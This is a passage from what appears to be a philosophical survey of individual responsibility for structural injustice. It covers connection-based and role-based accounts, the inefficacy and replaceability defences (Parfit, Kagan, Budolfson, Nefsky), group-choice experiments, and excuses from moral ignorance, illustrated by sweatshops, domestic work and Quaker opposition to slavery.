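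The concession also answers an objection from Goodin and Barry (2021), who doubted whether anyone would act on a responsibility they knew they could ignore without guilt (reported in Bulgan and Gentile 2024, *Structural Injustice in Contemporary Political Theory*). Discretion still makes neglect hard to recognise, since someone who campaigns for better housing and does nothing about clothing factories may have used her time well. But a person with money and free time who has never tried to change any of the unjust systems he lives in has a much weaker defence.

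### Is taking part what matters?

Another objection is that taking part in a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for being responsible for changing it. People who campaign against the trade in rhino horn don't usually buy it, yet they don't seem wrong to think they should oppose it. McKeown discusses a harsher case, in which parents sell teenage girls to Thai brothels, where contracts bind the girls to work until the owner decides they have repaid their price. The owners and customers are the most involved and have the least interest in change. If outsiders could help without much sacrifice, it seems they should.

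McKeown's solution is that everyone takes part in the global economy, so everyone has some connection with the brothels. This brings the outsiders back in, but it weakens the idea of connection. The activists' leaflets appealed to people who bought *these* clothes. It is much less persuasive to tell someone that he is responsible for the brothels because he buys bread at a supermarket.

The girls in the brothels are also part of the system, and it would be cruel to tell them they are failing to reform it. McKeown would excuse people who are unable to act. But a garment worker whose children would go hungry if she lost her job could still join a union. She may have a reason to join and a stronger reason not to.

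Perhaps participation seems important only because people who take part in a system have usually helped to cause the injustice, gained from it, or acquired some power over it, and these features matter more. Each of them is on Miller's list of grounds for remedial duty or among the additions to it. Young herself uses power to decide how much each person should do, so it is odd that she gives power no role in deciding who must do something at all.

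Young can reasonably answer half of this. She never denied that we have duties to help strangers, and she can say that the campaigners against the rhino trade are acting on such a duty. The seamstress has an additional claim on the people who sell and wear what she makes, because they rely on her work and she can expect fair terms in return. This reply does not cover the girls in the brothels, for whom the model needs an exception.

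### Complicity without bad intentions

Aragon and Jaggar (2018), in *Agency, complicity, and the responsibility to resist structural injustice*, accept much of Young's view but think that being connected to an injustice does not by itself explain why we have a duty. Learning of the connection gives us a reason to ask what we owe, but not an answer. People in rich countries are connected to so many injustices that none may feel urgent to them. Aragon and Jaggar also think that by emphasising the future, Young overlooks why the responsibility falls on some people and not on everybody.

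Aragon and Jaggar's example is migrant domestic work, the housekeeper's industry. The International Labour Organization estimated that in 2013 there were more than 67 million domestic workers worldwide, over 11 million of them migrants. Some countries make a migrant's right to stay depend on a single employer. Families in poor countries need the money these workers send home, while families in rich countries often lack public care for the old and the young, and women still do most of the housework. Aragon and Jaggar argue that even a woman who returns home safely with the wages her employer promised has taken part in an unjust industry, because it left her open to domination.

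On this view, people are structurally complicit if they act in ways that reinforce an unjust structure they take part in, whatever they intend. They do this largely out of habit. A household that thinks of care as women's work, and expects a foreign woman to do it cheaply, helps keep that expectation normal even if it treats its own housekeeper kindly. The old man, the son at home, the recruiter and the housekeeper herself are all complicit in this sense.

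Aragon and Jaggar hold that structural complicity requires no guilty state of mind but is not entirely innocent. They think it "often pointless" to work out how much blame each person deserves, because everyone is implicated and people who worry about their own share of guilt tend to put themselves at the centre. But those who go along with an injustice make it seem normal, which leaves them "morally compromised", and this is why they must help to put things right. Because Aragon and Jaggar separate complicity from blame, they think they can count the housekeeper as complicit without accusing her. They argue that leaving her out would treat her as a helpless victim.

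This middle position is hard to defend. If "compromised" is a criticism, it is strange to apply it to a woman who took the only job that would pay for her food and rent. If it isn't a criticism, structural complicity amounts to little more than contributing to an unjust process. Young had already based responsibility on such contributions, and Aragon and Jaggar thought her account left a gap. Structural complicity is a more convincing idea for people with real alternatives, such as a family that could easily do its own cleaning.

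They are also sceptical of a worried employer's two most likely responses, paying a housekeeper well and refusing to employ one. Paying well is admirable but does not change the industry. Refusing to employ a housekeeper does not end a person's involvement, because anyone in a rich country may go on benefiting from the migrants whom other people employ. They suggest supporting domestic workers' unions and campaigning against sponsorship visas, and they want men to do more of the housework.

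### Working from one's own role

In *What is My Role in Changing the System?* (2018), Robin Zheng offers another way to decide where to start. She argues that we are responsible for structural injustice through our social roles, for example as parents, colleagues, employers and citizens. Structures exist because people perform their roles as others expect, but those expectations never settle every detail of what a person does. As Marin explains, people can therefore use the freedom a role leaves them to push at its limits. Zheng's example is a professor who asks the dean to adopt a policy of gender-neutral language. She is still acting as a professor, but if the dean agrees, other people's roles change too. Zheng thinks a whole system changes when people throughout it do this. In a clothing firm, a buyer could ask what her suppliers pay their workers before she agrees on a price, even if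 nobody has told her to.

Marin doubts that this would change enough. The professor adds to her role without giving up any of its old expectations, and changes inside one institution may leave the larger structure unchanged. Marin observes that husbands and wives now share more of each other's roles, but society still expects families to provide care in private.

Marin thinks responsibility belongs to structural positions instead. A position is the combined result of many roles. For example, a woman may be a mother, a dean and a neighbour, and her position as a woman affects how people see her in each role. Her position also gives her access to particular resources and shared meanings, which she can use in unexpected ways. Marin illustrates this with the "wages for housework" campaign of the 1970s. The campaigners argued that employers depended on the unpaid work that fed, cared for and raised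 their workers, and that everyone mistook this work for love. By demanding a wage, women treated it as work, which made it easier to refuse. Marin does not claim that the campaign was the best political strategy.

Marin makes a related criticism of Young, who described political action as fellow citizens persuading each other. Students who campaigned against sweatshops had influence partly because the public regarded college students as respectable and knowledgeable. On Marin's account, they had a responsibility to use that influence because it came from their position.

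On this view, profiting does not make people responsible. Marin argues that benefiting from a structure does not by itself make people better able to change it, and that privileged and disadvantaged people are both responsible because they have some power to change it. This explains why domestic workers who form a union can achieve something their employers could not achieve for them. But it also gives the old man and his housekeeper the same kind of reason to act, and leaves out the fact that he has been living off her work. Anyone who thinks this fact matters will have to explain why in another way.

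### When the powerful could have stopped it

Young thought it reasonable for the executives of large retailers to feel indignant when activists blamed them for sweatshops. In her 2024 book, *With Power Comes Responsibility*, McKeown is much less forgiving. According to Bulgan and Gentile, the book divides structural injustice into three types. Structural injustice is pure when it arises entirely from social processes and no powerful agent could remedy it. It is avoidable when powerful agents could remedy it but fail to, and deliberate when they keep it going to exploit people for their own benefit.

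The housekeeper's situation could be any of these. If her lack of better offers results from thousands of separate decisions that no one could coordinate, the injustice is pure. If the government could let migrants change employers but does not, it is avoidable. If employers lobby to keep the visa rules because frightened workers accept lower wages, it is deliberate.

McKeown holds that ordinary people are not morally responsible for any type of structural injustice. They do have a political responsibility, which they meet by developing solidarity with those who suffer from it. McKeown argues that corporations can be morally responsible, including for past injustices. This view probably would not excuse the exacting son, because he is to blame for what he said to his father, whatever we think of the system around them.

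Several commentators on the book doubt that all the types are structural. Vittorio Bufacchi worries that McKeown's heavy reliance on power may remove what made the injustice structural. Rossella De Bernardi asks whether the label still fits when particular agents cause an injustice on purpose or could change it. One could answer that the housekeeper faces the same laws and prices whether or not somebody maintains them deliberately. The pure type has the opposite problem, because nobody has done wrong. David Estlund, whose work Bulgan and Gentile also discuss, compares structural harms to natural disasters and questions whether anyone can properly feel resentment in such cases.

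De Bernardi also questions how far the blame extends. A clothing company that cancels its orders when a factory raises wages is to blame for the resulting harm, but it is harder to blame the company for the rural poverty that makes people willing to work in the factory, even if the company profits from it. Bufacchi thinks McKeown needs to say more about what agents intend and foresee, which could help to settle such cases. Marin adds that change may depend on many less powerful people acting together, so we shouldn't leave it to the powerful alone.

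In *Political Responsibility and the Forms of Solidarity*, Owen (2024) argues that McKeown's examples reveal commitments that the theory does not spell out. One of these, as Bulgan and Gentile report, is about who should decide what to do. Young wanted workers involved largely because they know the most about their own situation, but Owen thinks justice also requires giving them a central say. If sweatshop workers oppose a boycott because they would lose their jobs, shoppers who want to show solidarity have a reason to listen, even if they are sure the boycott would work.

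## Whether one person's choice makes a difference

Someone who profits from exploitation can agree that it is wrong and that the system needs to change, and still see no reason to behave differently. "My share changes nothing," they may say, "and someone else would take my place." A shopper can say this about a shirt, an employee about a job and a shareholder about an investment. As an argument, it runs:

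1. How the workers fare gives me a reason to act differently only if they would fare better as a result.
2. My share is too small to affect how they fare.
3. If I withdrew, someone else would take my place and treat them no better.
4. So the workers would fare no better if I acted differently.
5. So how they fare gives me no reason to act differently.

The fourth line follows from either the second or the third, so the defence needs only one of them. Both are factual claims that may be true of one purchase or job and false of another. The first line is a moral claim, which Kutz rejects because he thinks taking part in a wrong is enough to make a person accountable for it.

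### The harmless torturers

The best-known attack on this kind of reasoning comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In what Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim, who starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the effect of any single turn, but by the end he is in severe pain. Then the torturers change their method. Each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but every torturer can truthfully say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

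Parfit thinks each torturer is acting just as wrongly as he did in the Bad Old Days, and he offers two explanations. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Suppose the full torture amounts to 1,000 units of pain per victim. A torturer used to inflict all of it on one person, and he now inflicts one unit on each of 1,000 people, for the same total. He wrongly treats the harm as small because it is spread over many people. Businesses can make this mistake too. A retailer that gets its suppliers to cut pay by one cent an hour for 10,000 workers takes $100 an hour from them.

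Some people deny that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. Parfit replies that, on their view, the severe pain after a thousand turns of the switch would be no worse than the mild pain at the start, which is absurd. If no single turn makes the pain worse, then the pain after one turn is no worse than before, the pain after two turns is no worse than after one, and so on. They can avoid this result only by denying that if one pain is no worse than a second, and the second is no worse than a third, then the first is no worse than the third.

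The other explanation appeals to what the torturers do together. Roughly, a person acts wrongly if he knows that others will suffer if enough members of a group act as he does, and he believes that enough of them will. Unlike Kutz's principle, this one does not require the members to share a plan, so it could apply to shoppers as well as airmen. Parfit prefers to rely on it because of another case, in which only one torturer turns up. The victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, and the torturer adds one imperceptible turn. Parfit is inclined to think that this torturer acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree. The group explanation still allows them to condemn the thousand torturers.

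### One shirt in a thousand

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) thinks that we can answer the defence without looking beyond the individual. He denies that the torturers' situation is possible as Parfit describes it. Suppose that after each turn of the switch we ask a victim whether he is in pain. He says no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change at some turn. At least one turn makes a difference he can perceive, and no torturer can be sure that his own turn doesn't.

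Kagan thinks purchases work in the same way. His example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Suppose a clothing shop orders 1,000 shirts for every 1,000 it sells. A customer who knows nothing else about the shop's sales has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering an order for 1,000 shirts. The expected effect of buying one shirt, meaning the average effect given the odds, is 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1 shirt. The size of the batch does not change this result, because a larger batch makes an order less likely but larger in the same proportion.

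Kagan points out that whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the total number sold, not on whether the buyer is the thousandth customer. If the shop sells exactly 3,000 shirts, all 3,000 customers made a difference, because the shop would have ordered fewer without any one of them. If it sells 3,400, none of them did, including the one who bought the 3,000th, because the next customer would have triggered the order instead. A buyer doesn't know which kind of total she will be part of.

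The argument relies on uncertainty, so it can fail when buyers know what effect their purchase will have. Kagan accepts that if reliable informants told him 66 other people would buy chickens that day, he would know that his own purchase made no difference, and the usual objection to it would disappear. By the same reasoning, an analyst at the shop's head office who can see the sales figures could buy a shirt with a clearer conscience than an ordinary customer. That is odd if we think the objection to buying the shirt is about the people who sewed it.

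The argument also estimates a shopper's expected effect on the number of shirts ordered, not on the amount of harm done. Kagan can assume that ordering more chickens means more suffering. Ordering more shirts may mean more underpaid work, but some of the workers would rather have that work than not. The shopper therefore needs evidence about wages and jobs to tell whether her expected effect on workers is good or bad.

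### Stock that absorbs the signal

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that buyers usually know more than Kagan's argument allows. In his example, Richard prints cheap paper T-shirts in his basement and for many years has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. He prints 20,000 at the start of each month and sells the leftovers to a neighbour, who burns them in his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows all this can be almost certain that her purchase will not take sales past 18,000.

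To put numbers on this, suppose that Richard sells an average of 15,000 shirts a month and that his monthly sales follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical swing) of 500. The table compares him with two shops that reorder regularly and with a version of Richard whose sales swing twice as much.

| Seller | Chance that one purchase triggers extra shirts | Extra shirts if it does | Expected effect, in shirts |
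|---|---|---|---|
| A shop that orders 1,000 for every 1,000 sold | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| A shop that orders 1,100 for every 1,000 sold, because 100 go to waste | 1 in 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.1 |
| Richard, with a typical swing of 500 | About 1 in 82 billion | 5,000 | 0.00000006 |
| Richard, with a typical swing of 1,000 | About 1 in 226,000 | 5,000 | 0.02 |

Budolfson is right about Richard. For Kagan's average to apply, the chance of triggering the larger print run would have to be 1 in 5,000, and it is far lower. Richard's customers have almost no effect because he has only one threshold and his sales never get close to it. Waste alone would not have this result, since a shop that regularly throws away some of its stock orders more for each shirt it sells, which makes the effect of one purchase slightly larger. If a shop reorders after every 1,000 sales, and its customers can't predict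 the total to within several hundred, the chance that one purchase triggers a reorder stays close to 1 in 1,000.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains are more like Richard's business, with some slack at every stage, and that the reliability of this slack matters more than its size. For example, some American ranchers lease grazing land from the government and tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow. A tiny change in the price of beef will not alter that number. If one shopper stays away, the shop may also cut its prices slightly and other people may buy more, which would cancel part of the effect.

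The philosopher Alastair Norcross, who used a calculation like Kagan's to argue against buying factory-farmed meat, maintains that such objections fail. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) raises a different problem. If slack in the supply chain removes one person's reason to stop buying, it may remove the group's reason too. A thousand customers could boycott Richard and he would still print 20,000 shirts, so they would have no more reason to boycott than one customer does.

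People who say that their own share changes nothing usually accept that everyone's shares together change a great deal. If a large enough boycott would make a clothing company order less, there must be some number of boycotters at which it would start to do so. A shopper who has no idea how many others will join has some chance of bringing the total to that number. She can be confident that her chance is negligible only if she knows roughly what the number is and how far the boycott is from reaching it. She may know this for an established product with steady sales, but not for a new one.

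### Helping without making the difference

A shopper who knows this may still have a reason not to buy if the first line of the defence is mistaken, and Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that it is. An act can help to bring about an outcome that would have happened without it. The act makes progress towards the outcome, as one of many votes does for a candidate who wins easily.

In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) denies that every contribution helps. In one example, two starving hikers are beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. One passer-by has $5, another has $10 and a third has only a quarter. The first two can buy three bars between them. Adding the quarter would be pointless, because the new total of $15.25 would still buy only three.

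Whether an act can help depends partly on whether the outcome is still open. Nefsky adapts a case of Parfit's in which 10,000 people each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart for 10,000 thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man only one extra drop, but how much relief the men get is still undecided and depends on how many people give. If a perfectly reliable machine were going to fill the cart anyway, an extra pint would be useless. Parfit similarly says that a latecomer has no reason to add a pint to a cart that is already full, because it would only make the cart overflow.

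Nefsky objects to Kutz on this basis. Someone deciding whether to add her pint of water wants to know whether it would do any good. Telling her that she would be doing her part in a joint project doesn't answer her question, because a pint that does no good hardly seems to be a part of it. If the aim is only to express concern for the men, she could do that without giving up her water, for example by holding up a banner.

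Nefsky's reply is most convincing where a good outcome still depends on what many people do. It is less clear how strong a reason it gives each person to help. Someone who is thirsty herself might reasonably keep a pint that could help but very probably won't, and a shopper on a low wage might reason the same way about buying a cheap shirt.

Katz (2023) argues in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* that a shopper can contribute to a wrong even if her purchase makes no difference to whether it continues. In Katz's example, Carla wants a dress from a national chain and learns that child slaves made it. The chain would stop stocking such dresses if fewer than 10,000 people a year bought them, but a million do. Katz holds that Carla would still contribute to the wrong by buying one. Similarly, if a motion needs three votes and gets four, no single vote was necessary,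 yet each is part of a combination that was enough to pass it. By contrast, someone who takes a discarded dress from the bin behind the shop contributes nothing.

Without some account like this, a shopper could refuse to buy a slave-made dress from a small trader, who might notice the lost sale, and then buy one from the chain with a clear conscience. Katz concedes that Carla's contribution is likely to be very small, and doubts that it makes most such purchases wrong all things considered.

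### When someone else would take the place

The claim that someone else will step in is much more plausible for jobs than for purchases. When a person declines a job, the employer is usually determined to fill it, whereas a shop may not sell the shirt that one customer leaves on the shelf. Nefsky discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a chemist called George is offered work on chemical weapons. If he refuses, someone with fewer scruples will take the post, and the results will be at least as bad. Many people still feel that George has a strong reason to refuse.

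Nefsky treats this as a separate problem, because the harm is inevitable and George would not help to prevent it by staying away. The question is why we should avoid being a cause of something that will happen anyway. Nefsky does think that even the last of Parfit's torturers has some reason not to turn the switch, when the victims' full suffering is already certain.

The effect of taking a job depends on what the next candidate would do. Suppose a clothing company needs someone to negotiate with ten factories, and the other candidate would push prices too low to cover decent wages at six of them. An applicant who would do so at two spares four factories by taking the job, while one who would do so at nine harms three more. Both could truthfully say that someone else would have done it, but this supports only the first applicant's choice. People can also easily imagine a replacement worse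 than the real one would be, as Lösener may have done.

Even if someone else would have taken the job, a person is not necessarily replaceable in everything he does once he has it. The negotiator alone decides whether to ask a factory what it pays, and Arendt's judges would want to know what he himself did.

With investments, replacement is often certain. An investor who sells existing shares must sell them to somebody, and the company neither gains nor loses money from the sale. The workers may be worse off if she had been voting for factory inspections at shareholders' meetings and the buyer never votes, or better off if the buyer is a fund that campaigns for better wages. Buying newly issued shares does give the company money, though a popular company may easily find it elsewhere. The seller keeps her past dividends, and someone else's willingness to buy her shares doesn't change where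 that money came from.

### Groups of eight

Economists have tested whether people act on this defence. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) had 252 participants, mostly students, choose between receiving money and saving mice. Falk and Szech (2017) describe the design in a working paper with the same title. The 124 participants who chose alone could each take €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live for about two years. They saw a video of the killing first. The other 128 chose simultaneously in groups of eight. Anyone who chose the killing received €10, but if even one member did so, all eight of the group's mice died.

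Significantly more people chose the killing in the groups. A member who refused could save the mice only if the other seven refused too, and the less likely people thought this was, the more often they took the money. In every one of the 16 groups, at least one person took it, so all 128 mice died. Some of the people who chose alone did save their mouse. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals, which the laboratories would otherwise have gassed. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

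People who reasoned this way were not necessarily mistaken. If each of the other seven members has a 40 per cent chance of taking the money, the chance that all seven refuse is 0.6⁷, or about 3 per cent. One more refusal then has a 3 per cent chance of saving eight mice, which is about a fifth of a mouse on average. But if each has only a 10 per cent chance of taking it, all seven refuse almost half the time, and one more refusal saves nearly four mice on average. The defence is therefore partly self-fulfilling, because people who believe it are more likely to take the money, which makes anyone else's refusal less likely to save the mice.

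The researchers repeated the experiment with a choice between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In the group version, one person who kept the money destroyed the whole group's donation of €120. Again, people in groups were more selfish. In another version, participants chose one after another, and once somebody had kept the money, hardly anyone after that tried to donate. When participants unexpectedly had to choose a second time, those in groups became more selfish, while those who chose alone did not change on average.

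People may exaggerate how selfish others are to excuse themselves, especially when researchers ask them after they have chosen. To check for this, Falk and Szech also paid people who took no part in the experiments to predict the results, and their estimates were very similar to the participants'. This makes it less likely that the participants' beliefs were only excuses. The experiments don't show whether those beliefs justified the choice. The defence was also stronger under the experiments' rules than it is in most markets, because a single selfish choice was enough to cause all the harm.

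### What the defence leaves standing

Even if the defence is sound in a particular case, it barely weakens the beneficiary pays principle. The fortunate son had no effect on how his father treated the housekeeper, but Butt's argument doesn't depend on his having had one. The son also can't excuse himself by saying that another relative would have taken the money, since he is the one who has it. Returning it would make a difference to the housekeeper, whatever his share in the original wrong.

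The strict view holds only in part. Arendt can still blame an official for what he did, but Lewis judged a person's guilt for failing to act by what that person could have done. A shopper who could have done nothing about factory wages therefore isn't guilty of failing to improve them.

Kutz's account still holds if Nefsky is wrong to think that useless participation gives us no reason for action. Lepora and Goodin's account still applies wherever the help could have made a difference, as the back-up assassin's could, though a small contribution will get a low score. If the help could never have made a difference, they would not call the person complicit.

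Young's model does not depend on any one person's effect, because she thought that people can meet their responsibility only by acting together. The defence that one person makes no difference could also be applied to campaigning, but it is harder to believe of the twentieth student to join a group lobbying a university than of a chain's millionth customer. A retailer that buys half of a factory's output can't say that its share is too small to matter. To claim that its choice makes no difference, it would have to show that the factory's next customer would pay no better.

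## Whether being part of the system excuses

Some people whose choices make a difference still think that nobody should blame them, because they did not design the system. When they say they were born into it, they may mean that they could not have known it was wrong, that they could not have refused to take part, or that refusing would have required too great a sacrifice. A person may have one of these excuses without the others. A slave-owner's heir may know that slavery is wrong and be able to free the slaves. A migrant worker may also know exactly how unfair her job is, but need it anyway.

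An excuse reduces or removes blame for an act without making the act right. *The Power of Excuses* distinguishes excuses from justifications with two examples. If a villain threatens to kill your child unless you compliment his hideous sweater, you are right to lie, so you don't need an excuse. If the police intimidate a witness into giving false testimony that convicts an innocent person, she has acted wrongly, but the pressure may excuse her. The paper argues that an excuse changes how other people may respond to a wrong but does not make every response inappropriate. Someone with a good excuse for profiting from exploitation could therefore still owe the victims an apology or the profits.

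### Not knowing that it was wrong

Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, begins with an example of a mistake about an ordinary fact. Ed strays onto private land while walking in the woods. He is to blame if he carelessly failed to notice clear signs, but not if he looked out for signs and somehow missed them, even though he could have looked up the property lines at the municipal office. The legal test for negligence is ordinary prudence, and Rosen thinks the moral test is similar.

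Rosen argues that ignorance about right and wrong can excuse people in the same way. He imagines a lord in ancient Sumer who trades in human beings, makes them work without pay and breaks up their families. In *Culpability and Ignorance* (Rosen 2003), the lord is a Hittite. The lord knows that being a slave is bad, as being sick is bad, but nobody around him has ever objected to slavery on principle. Rosen thinks that only "a moral genius" could have worked out that it was wrong. On this view, the lord acts wrongly but is to blame only if he is to blame for his ignorance. Michael Slote had already argued in 1982 that ancient slave-owners could not see what virtue required of them, partly because of their culture.

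The principle behind this argument, which Miller (2019) states in *Ignorance and Blame*, is that people are not blameworthy for what they could not reasonably be expected to avoid. It also applies to more recent wrongs. In another of Rosen's examples, an American father in 1952 saves money to send his sons to college but not his daughters. He grew up believing this was normal, and everyone he respects agrees. Rosen thinks the father treats his daughters unfairly but is not to blame, though he should apologise when they reproach him years later and make amends if he can. An employer who inherits a badly paid workforce in a town where all employers pay badly might make the same defence.

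Other philosophers think moral ignorance differs from ignorance of fact. If someone secretly replaces my sugar with arsenic and I put it in your tea, my mistake shows no lack of concern for you. But the lord knows what he is doing to his slaves and thinks their suffering doesn't matter enough to stop. Miller describes a rival view on which people are to blame whenever a wrong act expresses an objectionable attitude, even if we could not have expected them to know better. Elizabeth Harman argues in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* that many people are blameworthy although they believe they are doing nothing wrong and have not mismanaged their beliefs. Mason (2015), in *Moral ignorance and blameworthiness*, also doubts that blame always depends on a fault in how someone formed a belief.

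Both sides would excuse a shopper who, through no fault of her own, does not know how a factory treats the workers who make her shirts. They disagree about an employer who knows his workers' wages and hours and sees nothing wrong with them. Rosen's principle could excuse people for great callousness if everyone in their society were equally callous, but the rival view could blame people for attitudes they had no real chance to question.

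### Affected ignorance

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams thinks people usually did have a chance to know better. In a 1994 paper, she argued that the lack of objections to ancient slavery shows only that people did not question it, not that they were unable to. Anyone who can understand a statement can also deny it, and so can imagine a society without slaves. She suspected that much of the ignorance was affected, which means that people chose to remain ignorant because the truth would have been inconvenient. In her examples, the head of an investment bank insists on not knowing how the bank makes its profits, and a mother never asks how her son can afford his expensive presents, so both can truthfully say they did not know.

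In *Culture and Responsibility*, Benson accepts that ignorance is culpable more often than we like to admit, but he denies that it always is. Aristotle, a free man, had every reason to leave slavery unexamined, yet he examined it and concluded that some slavery was natural. Benson suggests that Aristotle's privileged life may have kept him from seeing evidence of what slaves were capable of, since he probably had little personal contact with them.

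Benson's stronger example is an enslaved man who has grown up thinking of slavery as a fact of nature and partly accepts it. He seems unlikely to be protecting a comfortable illusion. Perhaps he could, in some sense, have imagined a world without slaves, but that would not have given him a reason to think it was possible or better. Benson thinks the important question is whether other people could fairly expect the man to know, a view close to Rosen's principle.

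The historical evidence about antiquity mostly supports Slote and Rosen. In *The Bitter Chain of Slavery*, Bradley says the idea of slavery as a sin was totally alien to classical antiquity. The Hittites did know an epic called the *Song of Liberation*. According to von Dassow's *Song of Liberation* (2019), a poet composed the epic around 1600 BCE in Hurrian, a neighbouring language, and archaeologists found a version with a Hittite translation at the Hittite capital. But people can celebrate one liberation without condemning slavery, so the poem does not show that any Hittite rejected slavery.

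Even if the lord was blamelessly ignorant, his ignorance may not excuse him. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, points out that a person acts *from* ignorance only if he would have acted differently had he known the truth. If the lord would have kept his slaves anyway, his ignorance does not explain what he did. This suggests a test for people who say they did not know how a business made its money. If they carried on as before once they found out, it is harder to believe they had acted from ignorance.

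Guerrero also distinguishes people who have never considered a question from people who have considered it and don't know the answer. Someone in the second position takes a chance by going ahead. *You Oughta Know* describes such a person. *You Oughta Know* is a paper about when people ought to find things out, and its example is Erica, who loves her designer shoes and avoids information about the sweatshop where workers made them. She already suspects that something is wrong, which is why she doesn't look. (In experiments, too, people sometimes avoid information that might make a selfish choice uncomfortable.)

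Botting (2015), in *Inabilities, Excuses and Exemptions*, describes two suggestions about when people lose the excuse of ignorance. Nigel Pleasants argues that people begin to examine an accepted practice when dissenters attack it, though he thinks they may still have no settled reason to agree. Tracy Isaacs suggests talking to the people involved and calling their ignorance affected only if they ignore the evidence we give them. A shopper who has walked past activists handing out leaflets about sweatshops would find it hard to say that nobody objected, but may still not know whether a particular shirt came from one.

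Botting himself thinks that ignorance matters much less when people take part in a shared practice. In his view, a slave-owner who knows that slavery is wrong and one who doesn't are equally to blame for owning slaves, and affecting ignorance is a separate wrong. But he counts even passive acceptance as taking part, so his argument seems to leave the enslaved man in Benson's example open to blame, and blaming him would be cruel.

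### Reproach for people with an excuse

If we excuse people because everyone around them behaves the same way, we may help the practice continue. Writing about sexism in *Responsibility and reproach*, Calhoun (1989) accepts that people are not blameworthy for joining in a wrong that their society treats as normal and rarely criticises. But she argues that it can still be reasonable to reproach them, because reproach is part of how people learn that a moral standard exists and that it binds them.

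The daughters of the father in 1952 could therefore reproach him even if Rosen is right that he is not to blame. This may seem unfair, because reproach usually implies blame. *Relating Responsibly* argues that Calhoun presents a false dilemma and looks for other ways of understanding character and blame. In any case, once the father has heard the reproach, he can no longer say that the question never occurred to him, so Calhoun's argument works best for people's first mistakes.

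Young worried that people who feel accused become defensive. In *Responsibility and ignorance*, Hayward is less confident that privileged people will come to understand their responsibilities differently, because they may have a motive not to. Hayward argues that disruptive politics is crucial because it interrupts this ignorance.

### People who refused

Slave-owners among the Quakers of colonial Pennsylvania and New Jersey could not claim that nobody had objected to slavery. In *All Slave-Keepers That Keep the Innocent in Bondage, Apostates* (1737), Benjamin Lay attacked respected ministers who owned slaves, though they were hospitable, honest in business and kind to the poor, and the Quakers disowned him.

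John Woolman, a young Quaker, was working for a shopkeeper who sold a black woman and told him to write the bill of sale while the buyer waited. In his account, which is in the online library Documenting the American South, Woolman says he felt uneasy. But he was hired by the year, his master had told him to do it, and the buyer was an elderly Quaker, so "through weakness I gave way and wrote it". He then told both men that he thought slave-keeping was inconsistent with the Christian religion.

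Woolman's reasons for writing the document closely resemble the excuses of a cog in a machine, and he did not think they were good enough. He writes in *The Journal of John Woolman* that he later refused to write a similar document for a young man who said that he too was uneasy about slavery, but that his wife had received the slave as a gift. Woolman also turned down work on wills that left slaves to heirs, though he admitted that such work paid well and that he disliked offending respectable people. By 1776, the Quakers' Philadelphia Yearly Meeting was disowning members who would not free their slaves.

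Woolman also thought the desire for luxuries lay behind slavery, as EBSCO's *The Journal of John Woolman by John Woolman* explains. By the early 1770s, a small group of American Quakers were avoiding goods made by slaves, according to *Blood-Stained Sugar*, a chapter on the history of such boycotts.

Far more people did so in Britain in 1791 and 1792, when campaigners against the slave trade asked the public to give up West Indian sugar. In their best-known pamphlet, William Fox argued that for every pound of sugar "we may be considered as consuming two ounces of human flesh". The biographical page *William Allen* describes a January 1792 speech in which Allen, a young campaigner, called the consumer the "Master-spring" that drove the whole cruel machine.

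Nobody knows exactly how many people joined the sugar boycott. The title page of a 1792 edition of Fox's *An address to the people of Great Britain* claims that printers had produced 70,000 copies in four months and that more than 25,000 people had given up sugar and rum. *Anti-Saccharrites*, a page about a cartoon of the royal family drinking tea without sugar, cites an estimate of about 400,000 people by 1792. A history blog, *Slave sugar and the boycott of 1791*, gives well over 300,000 *families* by 1794, or about 1.5 million people at five to a family. Somebody may have confused people with families. The blog also says grocers reported a fall in demand of a third. *Put an End to Slave-Grown Sugar*, a less reliable page, says sales fell by more than a third in several parts of the country while sales of Indian sugar rose tenfold in two years.

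Even the lowest of these figures shows that ordinary shoppers could refuse slave-grown sugar. Most of them gave up a small pleasure or had to find sugar from elsewhere, and some probably saved money. Sellers had more to lose. *Put an End to Slave-Grown Sugar* mentions James Wright, a Quaker who gave up part of his business when he announced in March 1792 that he would stop selling sugar.

### Not being able to refuse

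The people who gave up sugar were still part of the slave economy, and some of them must have gone on wearing cotton that slaves had picked. Jugov and Ypi (2019), in *Structural injustice, epistemic opacity, and the responsibilities of the oppressed*, argue that nobody can act within a social structure without contributing to it. If "I could not refuse" means "I could not stop contributing altogether", it is true of nearly everyone. But Woolman, who could not leave the colonial economy either, could still refuse to write a bill of sale.

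The excuse therefore covers only what a person could not avoid. The heir to a factory could not refuse the food and schooling that its profits paid for when he was a child, so he is excused for having received them. Once he owns the factory, he can decide what to pay the workers, and his childhood does not excuse how he runs it.

Moody-Adams would hold the heir responsible for much more than this, because a culture survives only through what individuals choose to do. Benson replies that people also keep social norms going without choosing to, for example by the way they speak, sit or walk. The heir may have picked up a commanding manner without noticing it, but he can only set somebody's wages deliberately.

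Some people are unable to refuse. Aragon and Jaggar mention migrant domestic workers who cannot leave the country without their employer's permission. Arendt accepted that complete powerlessness excuses a person, and that lesser pressures can count in their favour. Most people who say they had no choice faced these lesser pressures, and mean that the alternative was worse than they were prepared to accept.

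### What refusing would cost

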